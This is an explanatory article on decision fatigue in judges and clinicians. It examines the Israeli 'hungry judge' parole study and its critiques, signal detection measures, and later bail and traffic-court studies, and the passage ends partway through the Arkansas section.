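# Decision fatigue in judges, clinicians and reviewers of AI proposals

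## What is decision fatigue, and how would it show?

Decision fatigue is a decline in the quality of a person's decisions, or a shift to the easier option, caused by having already made many decisions. Researchers have looked for it in people who handle one case after another with little pause, such as judges hearing parole requests, doctors seeing patients, nurses answering an advice line, and analysts issuing forecasts. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings, where judges granted parole much more often in the morning and after a food break than at other times. Decision fatigue could also affect people who review AI proposals, which are outputs of an AI system, such as a code change or a suggested diagnosis, that take effect only if a person approves them.

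Nearly all of this research compares decisions by when they were made. A session is the run of decisions between two breaks. A case's ordinal position is its place in that run, and time on task is how long the person has worked since the last break or the start of the shift. If decision fatigue exists, decisions should change as ordinal position or time on task increases, and the change should at least partly reverse after a rest. Many researchers also expect people to choose the default option more often as they tire. The default is the choice that takes least effort or leaves things as they are, such as refusing parole.

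### Definitions and near neighbours

Researchers do not agree on what decision fatigue means. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, define it as a drift towards less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier effortful ones builds up. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, define it as a deterioration in the quality of decisions after a long period of making them. A doctor who late in the day picks the quicker of two equally good treatments has decision fatigue under the first definition but not the second. *Decision fatigue experience of front-line nurses* uses the term for a state of tiredness together with impaired thinking and emotional control, which a nurse could be in without deciding anything differently.

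Maier and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of health professionals and judged that 45% of the quantitative tests gave clear evidence of an effect, but they said researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately. The 45% therefore combines results from tests that used different definitions.

Other conditions can produce similar changes in behaviour:

- Sleepiness depends on hours awake and on the body clock. A nurse who starts at midnight may be sleepy at her first call, before she has decided anything.
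- Hunger depends on the last meal. Lunch supplies food and rest together, so a recovery after lunch cannot by itself separate hunger from decision fatigue.
- Burnout builds up over months of strain, and a fifteen-minute break does not lift it. Some definitions blur this line. One that the AAFP, the American Academy of Family Physicians, quotes for its readers puts decision fatigue in a circular relationship with psychological distress.
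- Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on attention and working memory at a given moment. A very hard first case of the morning brings a high load and no decision fatigue at all. The load ends with the case, whereas decision fatigue would carry over into the next one.
- The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals during prolonged monitoring, as when someone watches a radar screen on which almost nothing happens. The watcher may make hardly any deliberate decisions. Screening scans for cancer sits somewhere in between, because the reader decides on every scan but very few contain a tumour.

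Choudhury and Saravanan also distinguish decision fatigue from physical fatigue, compassion fatigue (exhaustion from caring for people in distress) and alert fatigue (the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many). Boredom and low motivation are different from decision fatigue too, since a bored person may disengage without being worn out.

There is less dispute about what decision fatigue feels like. Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue*, interviewed 19 doctors, most of whom reported exhaustion that they linked to the number of decisions they made. Many small choices, such as whether a patient may have a sip of water, often tired them more than a few large ones, such as whether to put a patient on a breathing tube. They described their decisions in emergencies as fairly resistant to fatigue because they followed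 fixed routines. Such interviews are good evidence of the experience, but they cannot establish that the tired doctors made worse decisions.

### Outcome rates and correct decisions

Most field studies use an institution's existing records to measure how often one outcome occurs at each hour or position, such as parole granted, antibiotics prescribed or surgery recommended, rather than counting errors. Researchers then interpret a trend in that rate as fatigue, which requires assuming that one option is easier. This assumption is usually left unstated, but *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* is unusually explicit that it assumes prescribing an antibiotic is easier than withholding one, because it satisfies the patient and shortens the visit. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*,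 point out that the direction of the effect is seldom obvious beforehand and easy to rationalise afterwards. Researchers have counted both more prescribing and less surgery as signs of fatigue. Either interpretation may be right, but if fatigue can explain a rise in one outcome and a fall in another, researchers need independent evidence of which option is easier.

Even with the direction settled, a rate does not measure decision quality, which is how often decisions are correct by a standard independent of the decider, such as a confirmed cancer. Suppose a judge grants 65% of requests early in a session and 30% late. Those rates could mean that the judge was too generous early, wrongly refused requests late, or decided correctly throughout while the requests got weaker.

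### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish these possibilities. It took its modern form in the early 1950s, and psychologists first applied it to perception. In the theory, each case makes an impression of some strength on the decider. Deserving requests make a stronger impression on average, but the evidence is noisy, so some undeserving requests look strong and some deserving ones look weak. The decider sets a cut-off and approves any request whose impression is stronger than that.

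Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d prime", is the ability to tell good cases from bad ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. Their formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of deserving cases that get a yes. The false alarm rate is the share of undeserving cases that get a yes. The function z turns a proportion into a distance along the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from its mean: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two kinds of case apart at all, and larger values mean better discrimination. A negative c means a leaning towards yes, a positive c a leaning towards no. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses that reading.)

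*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through a case with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.50 and −0.50, so d′ = 1.50 − (−0.50) = 2.00 and c = −½(1.50 − 0.50) = −0.50. This d′ means good discrimination, and the negative c means some bias towards answering yes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the judge hears 200 early requests and 200 late ones, and that exactly 100 in each batch deserve to succeed. Early on, the judge grants 90 of the deserving requests and 40 of the undeserving ones, which makes 130 of 200, or 65%. The late rate of 30% means 60 grants, which could be very different mixes of deserving and undeserving requests.

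| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Granted | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.40 | 65% | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Late: stricter only | 0.53 | 0.07 | 30% | 73% | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Late: stricter and less discerning | 0.40 | 0.20 | 30% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Late: stricter and more discerning | 0.58 | 0.02 | 30% | 78% | 2.26 | 0.93 |

A researcher with only the "Granted" column cannot tell the last three rows apart, even though the judge gets markedly worse in one of them and slightly better in another. In the "stricter only" row, the grant rate falls by more than half while the share of correct rulings hardly changes, because wrongful grants drop from 40 to 7 and wrongful refusals rise from 10 to 47. Whether that is worse depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which a statistician cannot decide for the court. It is still troubling that two prisoners with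 identical cases would get different answers depending on when the judge heard them.

The share of correct decisions is a better measure than an outcome rate, but it still depends on both sensitivity and criterion. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people taking a memory test, both with a d′ of 2.0. One scores 84% correct and the other 74%, only because the second says yes much more readily. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion. Mistaking this for a loss of sensitivity can lead someone to work on the inspectors' eyesight or attention instead of their readiness to call an item faulty.

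d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from good cases and from bad cases follow normal curves with equal spread. Researchers can't check this from yes-or-no answers alone. They need graded confidence ratings, which courts and clinics rarely record. The bigger obstacle in practice is that both formulas require a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and nobody can compute either without knowing which cases deserved a yes.

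### What a convincing study needs

Four ordinary processes can produce a trend over a session even when the decider is not fatigued. The kinds of case that arrive late may differ from those that arrive early. The decider may take a break before a case that looks long, so that fewer long cases fall late in the session (selective stopping). A decider who is running late may hurry or postpone decisions. Decisions may also change with the time of day, for example because other services close or because of the body's daily rhythm.

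Ruling these out, and finding out whether decisions actually got worse, takes five things.

1. The order of cases must be unrelated to their merit. Take a judge who grants 90% of deserving requests and 10% of undeserving ones all day long. If about 69% of the early requests are deserving and 25% of the late ones, this perfectly steady judge grants 65% early and 30% late. Appointment lists and court schedules can easily create such an imbalance. On the Swedish medical advice line that Andersson and colleagues studied, calls reach nurses in near-random order, so nobody can save the hard ones for last.

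2. Researchers must know when the breaks were. Without that they cannot say where a session starts or test for recovery. Andersson and colleagues had only call times, so they inferred breaks from gaps of 8 to 40 minutes, and they concede that some of those gaps may have been paperwork.

3. Fatigue must come apart from clock time. Overlapping shifts make this possible. In the early afternoon on the Swedish line, nurses from the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and nurses from the afternoon shift for 0.6 hours, and both groups took calls from the same pool of patients. A plain plot by hour would have misled: nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 in the morning and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues put that rise down to things like the types of call coming in and the opening hours of local clinics.

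4. There must be an independent standard of correctness, and it must cover both answers. Wixted gives the example of someone who says yes to all 25 faces they saw earlier: the score is perfect, but the person might say yes to every face in the world. Field data often have this gap. A parole board can learn whether the prisoners it released reoffended, never whether the ones it refused would have. Andersson and colleagues lack such a standard as well. They recorded how urgent nurses rated each call and how often a nurse gave her own most usual rating for that type of call, and neither tells whether the rating was right. A study that meets every other condition on this list can show that decisions shift with fatigue, but not that they deteriorate.

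5. Researchers must fix the analysis in advance. Fatigue can excuse almost any pattern after the fact. Some of the doctors whom Schiessl and colleagues interviewed said that tiredness made them more impulsive, others that they put decisions off or left them to the next shift. A tired nurse might end calls sooner because she asks less, or later because she thinks more slowly. The strongest safeguard is a registered report, a study whose hypotheses and analysis pass peer review before anyone knows the results. Andersson and colleagues worked this way. They explored 203,100 earlier judgments to find fair comparisons, wrote down exact rules for which calls to include, and got access to the new data only after the journal had accepted the plan.

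## Did Israeli judges grant parole less often as sessions wore on?

Judges on two Israeli parole boards granted parole less often as sessions wore on. The fall was very steep, but how much of it fatigue caused is disputed. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The two boards handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests, and the judges had an average of 22.5 years of experience. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker as advisers. About 78% of the requests were for parole. The rest were for changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment, such as the removal of a tracking device or a move to another prison.

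A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, in three sessions separated by a late-morning snack and lunch. The snack break lasted 38 minutes on average, and lunch lasted 57. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after each meal.

This became known as the hungry judge effect. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who edited the paper for its journal, wrote in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that fatigue and hunger probably both played a role. Danziger and colleagues suggested more cautiously that repeated decisions deplete a judge's mental resources and push the judge towards the default of refusing parole. They conceded that they had not measured those resources or the judges' mood, and could not separate the effects of food and rest.

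The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the crime, earlier prison terms, months served, whether a rehabilitation programme was available, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. They also tried to separate the effect of the number of decisions from that of the time spent. Each predicted refusals when tested alone, but only the number of decisions did when they tested both together. They read this as a hint that making decisions tires judges more than the passing of time does. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two measures were closely correlated (0.72).

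### What counted as a refusal

Danziger and colleagues classed 64.2% of the rulings as rejections, but 48.4% of those were deferrals, in which the judge postponed the case by about a month on average. Out of every 100 rulings, about 36 were favourable, 33 were final refusals and 31 were deferrals. They grouped refusals with deferrals because the prisoner stays in prison either way. This grouping is reasonable for testing whether judges drift towards leaving things as they are, but less so for testing whether tired judges turn people down, since a judge may defer simply because a document is missing.

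"Extraneous factors in judicial decisions" also offers evidence that refusing parole is easier. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, and the written verdicts ran to about 90 words against 47. It is harder to say whether refusing also takes less mental effort, because a judge who grants parole may just have more to write down. The two-minute difference also matters because it could produce a decline in the rate of favourable rulings without any fatigue.

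Their graph of the decline shows only the first 95% of the data from each session, because sessions varied greatly in length and few cases occupied the latest positions. That omission matters for the same reason.

The authors had no record of which prisoners deserved release, so nothing in the study measures whether a ruling was right.

### Were the late cases weaker?

Whether the decline reflects fatigue depends on how the cases were ordered. Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons for thinking the order was unrelated to merit. The judge chose when to take a break but learned the details of a case only when the prisoner came in. With rare exceptions, the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a separate room where they could not follow the proceedings. Prisoners seen before and after a break also had similar measured characteristics.

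Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell University, said in Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011) that the finding was too neat to be plausible and that the judges might have ordered their cases without the researchers realising it. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

Later that year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, re-examined data from the original study, added 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days, and interviewed three lawyers and a parole judge, among others. They concluded that the order of cases was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within a session they usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole regardless of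 when the board heard them. This ordering would make the parole rate fall during each session and recover after each break even if the judges never tired.

The original authors replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. They also denied that boards grouped cases by prison, although they had data on the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days. They did not report whether the decline became smaller once they controlled for lawyers, as Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, and that result matters more than whether some decline remained. Their explanation that case order depended on when lawyers arrived is also incomplete, because it cannot explain when prisoners without lawyers were heard. In later data from the same setting, more than half the prisoners had no lawyer.

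### A judge who never tires

Glöckner proposed a different explanation, which works even if cases arrive in random order. He used a computer simulation to test how selective stopping (not starting a long case just before a break) would alter the record of a tireless and unbiased judge.

1. He generated 10,000 cases in random order and gave each a 36% chance of being one that ends in a favourable ruling, the same share as in the real data.
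2. He gave each case a length. Favourable cases averaged 7.37 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.21, as in the real data, with random variation around those averages.
3. The judge works through the cases in order and has 60 minutes per session.
4. If the next case would take her past the limit, she ends the session, and that case becomes the first of the next one.
5. Glöckner then worked out the share of favourable rulings at each ordinal position.

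The share of parole requests granted fell sharply towards the end of the session and recovered at the start of the next. For this to happen, the judge needs only a rough idea of how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, and doesn't have to guess how it will turn out.

Suppose that 15 minutes remain. Almost any case will fit, so the judge starts whatever comes next, and 36% of the cases she hears are favourable. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, against 46% of unfavourable ones. Out of 100 cases that might come next, the numbers work out like this:

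| With five minutes left | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases that might come next | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| Short enough to start now | 4.3 | 29.4 | 13% |
| Held over to open the next session | 31.7 | 34.6 | 48% |

The favourable share of the cases she hears drops from 36% to about 13%, although she would rule on each of the 100 cases the same way at any hour. The next session opens with a high rate because the cases she holds over are more likely than usual to be favourable, as the bottom row shows.

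Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops only after a case has run past the limit, and the decline vanished. Whether such a judge hears a ninth case depends on how long the first eight took, not on the length of the ninth. But a decline returned when he added two features of the real study: a slight tendency for each ruling to resemble the one before, and the omission of the last 5% of each session's cases. Dropping the final cases tends to remove the one that runs past the limit, which is usually long and therefore more often favourable. With both features, the favourable rate fell by roughly 15%.

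How much of the real decline selective stopping can explain depends mainly on whether the judges had any idea what was coming. Danziger and colleagues maintained that they did not, and reported that the type of case a judge had just decided had no effect on whether a break followed. That check doesn't test for selective stopping, which depends on the case about to start. But nobody has shown that the judges could see the next file. The interviews suggest some planning around finishing a prison's cases, but not around avoiding a long one.

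The size of the simulated fall also depends on how much case lengths are assumed to vary. In the version worked through above, Glöckner used a standard deviation of two minutes, although the real figure was about five, because a larger one would have produced many cases of negative length. He also ran a version with a skewed distribution, which allows a realistic spread without negative lengths, and reported that it led to similar conclusions. The favourable share does fall in that version too, but by less. With its figures, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones would be heard in the five-minute example, making the favourable share 28% instead of 13%. The expected share would not drop below about 25%, however little time remained. Selective stopping can therefore produce a clear decline under realistic conditions, but a fall to almost nothing requires case lengths that vary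 much less than the real ones did.

Glöckner estimated that selective stopping could account for a drop of 15% to 45%, only part of the observed fall of about 60 percentage points. His simulated sessions opened with about 45% of rulings favourable, compared with 65% in the real sessions. The real rate was also high first thing in the morning, when few cases should have been held over from the day before.

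### Is the effect too large to be true?

Glöckner also converted the fall into a standard measure of effect size, Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. (It has nothing to do with the d′ of signal detection theory.) He took the rate at the end of a session as 5%. The first step is to turn each rate into odds, the chance of a favourable ruling divided by the chance of an unfavourable one:

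Early odds = 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.857

Late odds = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526

Odds ratio = 1.857 / 0.0526 ≈ 35

d = ln(35.3) × √3/π = 3.56 × 0.551 ≈ 1.96

The last line assumes that each ruling depends on whether a hidden score clears a cut-off. If the scores follow a logistic curve, which looks much like the normal curve, the natural logarithm of the odds ratio measures how far the scores have moved relative to the cut-off, and multiplying it by √3/π converts that distance into standard deviations.

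In a 2017 blog post, the psychologist Lakens argued that a psychological cause could not produce an effect this large. A d of about 2 is the size of the height difference between 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands, about 13 centimetres. He wrote that if hunger affected the mind that strongly, society would have adapted long ago by stopping teaching before lunch and making it illegal to drive at that hour. In a large review of effects in social psychology, he found only a few of similar size, and those were close to true by definition, such as the finding that personality traits are stable over time. He concluded that researchers should dismiss the result unless someone could show a mechanism capable of producing such an effect.

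The argument is strong against one explanation, ego depletion, which is the theory that self-control uses up a limited resource. Danziger and colleagues drew on this theory, but a replication by 23 laboratories found an effect of only d = 0.04. The same process seems unlikely to be about fifty times as powerful in a courtroom. Danziger and colleagues also surveyed judges, criminologists and social workers from the boards. None of these groups knew that a case's position affected the outcome, which is odd because they had sat through the hearings.

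But "impossible" goes too far. The figure of 1.96 compares the highest part of the curve with the lowest, where there were few cases. Danziger and colleagues also compared the first three and last three cases of a session for similar prisoners. Among men with no earlier prison term who had served 4 to 12 months, the favourable rate was 61% early and 27% late, a d of about 0.8. Among those who had served longest, it was 63% and 9%, a d of about 1.6. These effects are large and based on small groups, but most are well below 2.

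A large d also does not require a large change in the judge, because d is the shift divided by the spread of the cases. Suppose a board scores every request out of 100 and a tired judge raises the pass mark by 10 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15, d is 0.67. If most requests are about equally strong and the standard deviation is only 5, the same change gives a d of 2. Height is different, because a person's height does not depend on where somebody else sets a cut-off. A judge who faces many borderline requests could decide many of them differently after a slight change in strictness, with no great loss of mental ability.

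Lastly, the objection casts doubt on the cause of the pattern, but not on its existence. A rule about who goes last can produce an effect of any size. The fall is so large that fatigue probably did not produce all of it by itself, and something about the scheduling or the counting contributed.

### Does granting parole tire judges more than refusing it?

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, used the original data to test the proposed explanation, assuming for the test that the order of cases was random. They found the same pattern, with the favourable rate falling from about 60% at the start of each session to about zero at the end. Their graph included every position with at least two rulings, so the original study's choice to plot only the first 95% of the data cannot by itself have created the decline.

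They then drew out a consequence of the theory that others had missed. If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, each request a judge grants should deplete them more than a refusal would. The more requests they have granted in a session, the less likely they should be to grant the next one.

The data showed the opposite. In their main model, each additional case lowered the log-odds of parole by 0.42, and each parole already granted in the session raised them by 0.36. The odds for the next prisoner therefore fell by about a third after a refusal but by only about 6% after a grant, because the two effects nearly cancelled out. Danziger and colleagues reported a version of this in 2011, but only as evidence that judges were not filling a daily quota of favourable rulings.

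Daljord and colleagues discuss a possible flaw in this test. If some judges tire faster than others, a model that treats them all alike will find runs of similar rulings even when no ruling affects the next. So they estimated the effects separately for each judge. The average effect of an earlier grant shrank from 0.36 to 0.17, which suggests that differences between judges had produced part of the original effect. Two of the eight judges still showed a clear effect opposite to the one the theory predicts. At most one judge fitted all of the theory's predictions, and another showed no sign of a decline. Most of the others had made too few rulings to tell.

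This counts against the idea that judges run out of the effort needed to say yes. It does not rule out ordinary fatigue, in which deciding any case is tiring, whatever the outcome. But that looser theory is much harder to test, according to the paper, because a tired judge who relies on first impressions could just as easily become more lenient. The runs of similar rulings can also be explained without psychology. If a board hears clients of the same lawyer together, or leaves prisoners without lawyers until last, similar cases will come in a row. The test cannot detect this because it assumes that cases are heard in random order.

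### New rulings from the same setting

The best evidence on whether the decline is real comes from 804 newly collected parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, nearly all from the first two years. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed them in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. The paper examines whether releasing prisoners early makes them less likely to return to prison, and it uses a case's place in the session as a source of chance variation in who got released. Two of its four authors, Levav and Avnaim, also co-wrote the 2011 paper, so this is not an independent replication. It is also a discussion paper, a format for preliminary work that may still change.

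The parole rate again fell over a session, from about 60% to about 30%. That fall is equivalent to an odds ratio of 3.5 and a d of about 0.7, roughly a third of the 2011 figure. Elsewhere the paper puts the advantage of an early place at up to 20 percentage points. In the raw data, each further case in a session lowered the chance of parole by 2.1 percentage points, or 1.4 after adjustment for the judge, the day, the prisoner and other factors. Position alone accounted for about 4% of the variation in outcomes.

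Meier and colleagues suggest that the decline may have been so much smaller because they kept the last cases of each session, which the 2011 graph left out. That can hardly be the main reason, because the reanalysis of the original data also kept those cases and still found a fall to about zero. The treatment of deferrals may matter more. Judges deferred more often late in a session, and the 2011 study counted deferrals as rejections, whereas the new study left them out of its main analysis. Counting them as "no parole" in the new data steepened the adjusted decline from 1.4 to 1.6 points per case. How deferrals were counted probably also explains much of the difference in overall grant rates. Judges granted 58% of requests in the new data and 36% in the old, but removing deferrals from the old figures would raise the 36% to about 52%.

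#### The lawyer explanation

Meier and colleagues confirmed one part of the 2011 objection, that prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer. Of 12 characteristics, only having a lawyer clearly differed by position. Lawyers were present 17 percentage points more often in the first three cases of a session than afterwards, and a prisoner with a lawyer was 18 percentage points more likely to get parole, other things being equal.

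If an extra 17% of prisoners had an 18-point advantage from having a lawyer, the overall parole rate would rise by roughly 3 points. But prisoners in the first three positions still had an advantage of about 12 points after adjustment for lawyers and the other factors in the analysis. Lawyers therefore account for some of the decline in these data, but not most of it.

The decline persisted when cases were reweighted so that lawyers were about equally common early and late, and it appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without. It stayed close to 1.4 points per case after adjusting for the lawyer's experience or for the prisoner's prison. The prison adjustment addresses the claim that boards grouped cases by prison. The decline was also no smaller when the comparison was limited to cases that the same judge heard in the same session. Sessions with many quick refusals can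 fit in more cases, so comparing across sessions would fill the late positions with refusals.

None of this rules out a difference that the files do not record, such as other charges pending against the prisoner. The authors estimate that hidden differences would have to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to account for the decline. That is reassuring if the recorded facts are a fair guide to the hidden ones, which no one can check.

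#### The time-management explanation

If judges postpone long cases until after a break, cases at the start of a session should be longer than cases at the end. Meier and colleagues found that case length barely changed, rising by 0.04 minutes with each later position.

However, the estimate has a standard error of 0.16 minutes, so the data are also compatible with cases getting shorter by about a quarter of a minute at each position. Over eight cases, that would add up to about two minutes, the same as the gap between favourable and unfavourable rulings in the 2011 study. This test alone cannot rule out a fair amount of selective stopping.

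The other tests are more persuasive. Selective stopping affects cases at the start and end of a session, so if it explained the decline, removing those cases should largely eliminate it. Removing the first three cases of every session, or the last three, made the decline smaller, but it remained substantial. Removing cases from the last five minutes of each session hardly changed it, and neither did adjusting for the length of the previous case. Judges may well have held over some long cases, but they also became less likely to grant parole over the middle of a session, where Glöckner's mechanism should have little effect.

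#### Were the later rulings worse?

Unlike the old data, the new data record whether prisoners later returned to prison, and 42% did. Each later position in a session raised that figure by about one percentage point. Meier and colleagues infer that missing out on parole because of a late place made prisoners more likely to reoffend. If so, the late refusals did harm, and the judges would have done better to stay as lenient as they were at the start of the session.

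The same results could arise without fatigue if riskier prisoners tended to come later, because judges would refuse them more often and they would return to prison more often. The size of the estimate gives some reason to worry about this. Taken literally, it means that early release cut a borderline prisoner's chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points, although it shortened sentences by only a few months. An Argentine study cited in the paper found that replacing prison with electronic monitoring reduced reoffending by 11 to 16 points. The margin of error on the Israeli estimate runs from about 13 points to more than 100, so the true effect may be quite modest. Even so, an estimate that large may be a sign that late cases differed from early ones in some way that the researchers could not measure.

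The two sets of records together indicate that the judges probably became stricter as a session went on, by closer to 10 or 20 percentage points than 60. The evidence that fatigue was the reason is weaker, because no one measured how tired the judges were. Neither study can show whether the judges' sensitivity fell or only their criterion moved.

### The hungry judge as an argument for automation

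When somebody objects that algorithms are biased, people who favour automated decision aids in courts often answer that human judges are biased too, and that some keep people in prison because they are hungry. Almost any software would look like an improvement on a justice system like that.

However, the argument rests on the most extreme version of the finding. Software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending can itself disadvantage an ethnic group, even if its makers leave ethnicity out, because other facts about a person are correlated with it. Companies often keep the workings secret, and judges may trust the score too much. A government weighing these risks needs a realistic estimate of how judges perform without the software, and a fall from 65% to almost nothing is not realistic. Exaggerating judges' failings can also damage public trust in the courts, which is difficult to rebuild.

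Even if the original finding were entirely correct, it would support other remedies before using machines to replace or overrule judges. If judges tire, courts can give them more breaks, as Meier and colleagues suggest. If boards leave prisoners without lawyers until last, they can change the order or provide lawyers. Replacing or overruling a judge's decision with a machine's would require evidence that the machine is right more often, and the 2011 study did not measure how often the judges were right.

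## Do other courts show the same decline?

Judges in other courts show a much smaller decline than the Israeli parole judges did, or none, and American asylum judges become more lenient as they work through their cases. Most of this research is about bail, traffic charges and asylum. Very little is about sentencing, although most people who worry about tired judges are probably thinking of longer sentences.

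### Bail hearings in a large American city

*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) examined 96,318 arraignments that 41 judges conducted between 2010 and 2015. An arraignment is a defendant's first appearance in court after an arrest. If the case continues, the judge either releases the defendant unconditionally or imposes a restriction. The restriction is nearly always bail, which is money the defendant forfeits by failing to return to court. Only about 7% of defendants could pay their bail on the spot, so defendants usually went to jail when a judge set bail.

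The court's routine suits the question well because it leaves little room for selective stopping. One judge sits from 9am to 5pm, with lunch from 1pm to 2.15pm, and another sits from 5pm to 1am, with dinner at about 9.15pm. Judges rarely take other breaks. Defendants appear roughly in the order of their arrests, because the law requires an arraignment within 24 hours. Judges generally learn the details of a case only when it begins, so they cannot tell beforehand which cases will be long.

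The raw release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9am and 11am, and by almost 10 points between 5pm and 6.30pm. But the share of felonies, the type of lawyer and the split between the court's two main courtrooms also varied over the day. Shroff and Vamvourellis therefore adjusted for the charge, the defendant's criminal record and missed court dates, the type of lawyer, the courtroom, the judge and several personal characteristics. Their method combines two models. One uses a case's characteristics to predict when it comes up, and the other uses those characteristics and the time to predict release. With enough data, the combined estimate is correct if either model is correct, provided the records include everything that affects both timing and release.

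After this adjustment, the release rate fell by about 6 percentage points both between 10am and 1pm and between 6pm and 9.15pm. It stayed level in the sessions after lunch and after dinner. Judges released 58% of defendants overall, so a 6-point fall is roughly from 61% to 55%. That is a Cohen's d of about 0.14, compared with about 0.7 in the newer Israeli data.

Lunch had no detectable effect on the release rate, which was 0.5 points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before it (95% confidence interval −2 to 3 points). Cases just before and just after lunch had similar characteristics, so which side of the break a case fell on was probably close to random. If the judges had tired over the morning and lunch had refreshed them, the release rate should have recovered most of its 6-point drop, but the confidence interval excludes a rise that large. Dinner made no clear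 difference either, but that test is weaker because judges sometimes worked through dinner.

This is an odd pattern for fatigue. The judges would have to tire over the morning, stay just as tired through a 75-minute lunch, and then tire no further in the afternoon. An unrecorded change in the cases would explain the morning decline at least as well. Unrecorded differences could also hide fatigue. Shroff and Vamvourellis give the example of rude defendants appearing at 3pm and polite ones at 5pm, so that a judge who was getting stricter might release the same share at both times. They think it implausible that such differences would almost exactly cancel out fatigue in every session where the rate stayed level.

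#### Agreement with prosecutors

It is hard to say what the default decision is at an arraignment, since bail is not the obvious choice for a first offender on a minor charge, nor is release for someone who has repeatedly missed court. So Shroff and Vamvourellis also tested whether judges agreed with the prosecutor more often as a session went on, using 39,157 cases from 2013 to 2015. Prosecutors asked for release in 23% of these cases, and judges agreed 99% of the time. Prosecutors asked for bail in 76%, and judges set some bail in 57% of those. The overall rate of agreement hardly changed over any session and did not change significantly after lunch.

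If prosecutors had kept asking for bail at the same rate, the 6-point decline in releases would have meant that judges sided with them in about six more cases per hundred. Agreement stayed level, although the release rate followed the same pattern in the 2013–2015 data as in the full data. Prosecutors may have asked for bail more often later in the session, either because the cases were more serious or because the prosecutors themselves had become stricter. Alternatively, the estimates may be too imprecise to show a rise in agreement of that size.

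Agreement with the prosecutor is an imperfect measure of whether a judge took the easier option. Judges turned down more than 40% of prosecutors' requests for bail, so they did not routinely defer. When they did set bail, they rarely chose the amount the prosecutor asked for. Shroff and Vamvourellis got much the same result when they counted a judge as agreeing only if the bail set was within $1,000 of the request.

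A defendant's chance of release seems to have depended more on the judge than on the time of day. Among men charged with misdemeanour assault who had no earlier convictions or missed court dates and had the same type of public lawyer, judges' release rates had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points. The release rates of two judges, one a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below, would differ by nearly 20 points, about three times the decline before lunch.

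Shroff and Vamvourellis had only a random sample of arraignments, so they knew the time of each case but not where it fell in the order of cases. They also had no cases that ended at the arraignment with a dismissal or a guilty plea, so they could not have detected judges dismissing fewer cases when tired.

#### A smaller study in New Jersey

Torres and Williams (2022) used observations of 284 bail hearings before two judges in New Jersey in *Tired Judges?*. They used case order and session length as stand-ins for fatigue. The observers also noted how much the judge engaged with the defendant, which court records do not capture. The study found that fatigue measured this way reduced one judge's engagement and affected the bail amounts that both judges set. According to Shroff and Vamvourellis's summary of the study, it did not make either judge more or less likely to depart from the prosecutor's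 recommendation.

The finding about engagement is useful because a judge could listen less without changing any outcome. But it holds for only one of two judges, and it may reflect the order of cases rather than fatigue. If simple cases come last, a judge will have less to ask about them.

### Traffic court in Arkansas

The clearest decline outside Israel is in the dismissal of traffic charges. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) covers the traffic cases that courts in Pulaski County, Arkansas, closed in 2019 and 2020. Most drivers paid their tickets, and 16,513 charges reached a hearing. At an arraignment, the driver enters a plea and the judge can dismiss charges. The hearings the researchers watched took about a minute each. If the driver pleads not guilty and the judge cannot dismiss the charge at once, the case goes to trial, which takes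 an hour or two.

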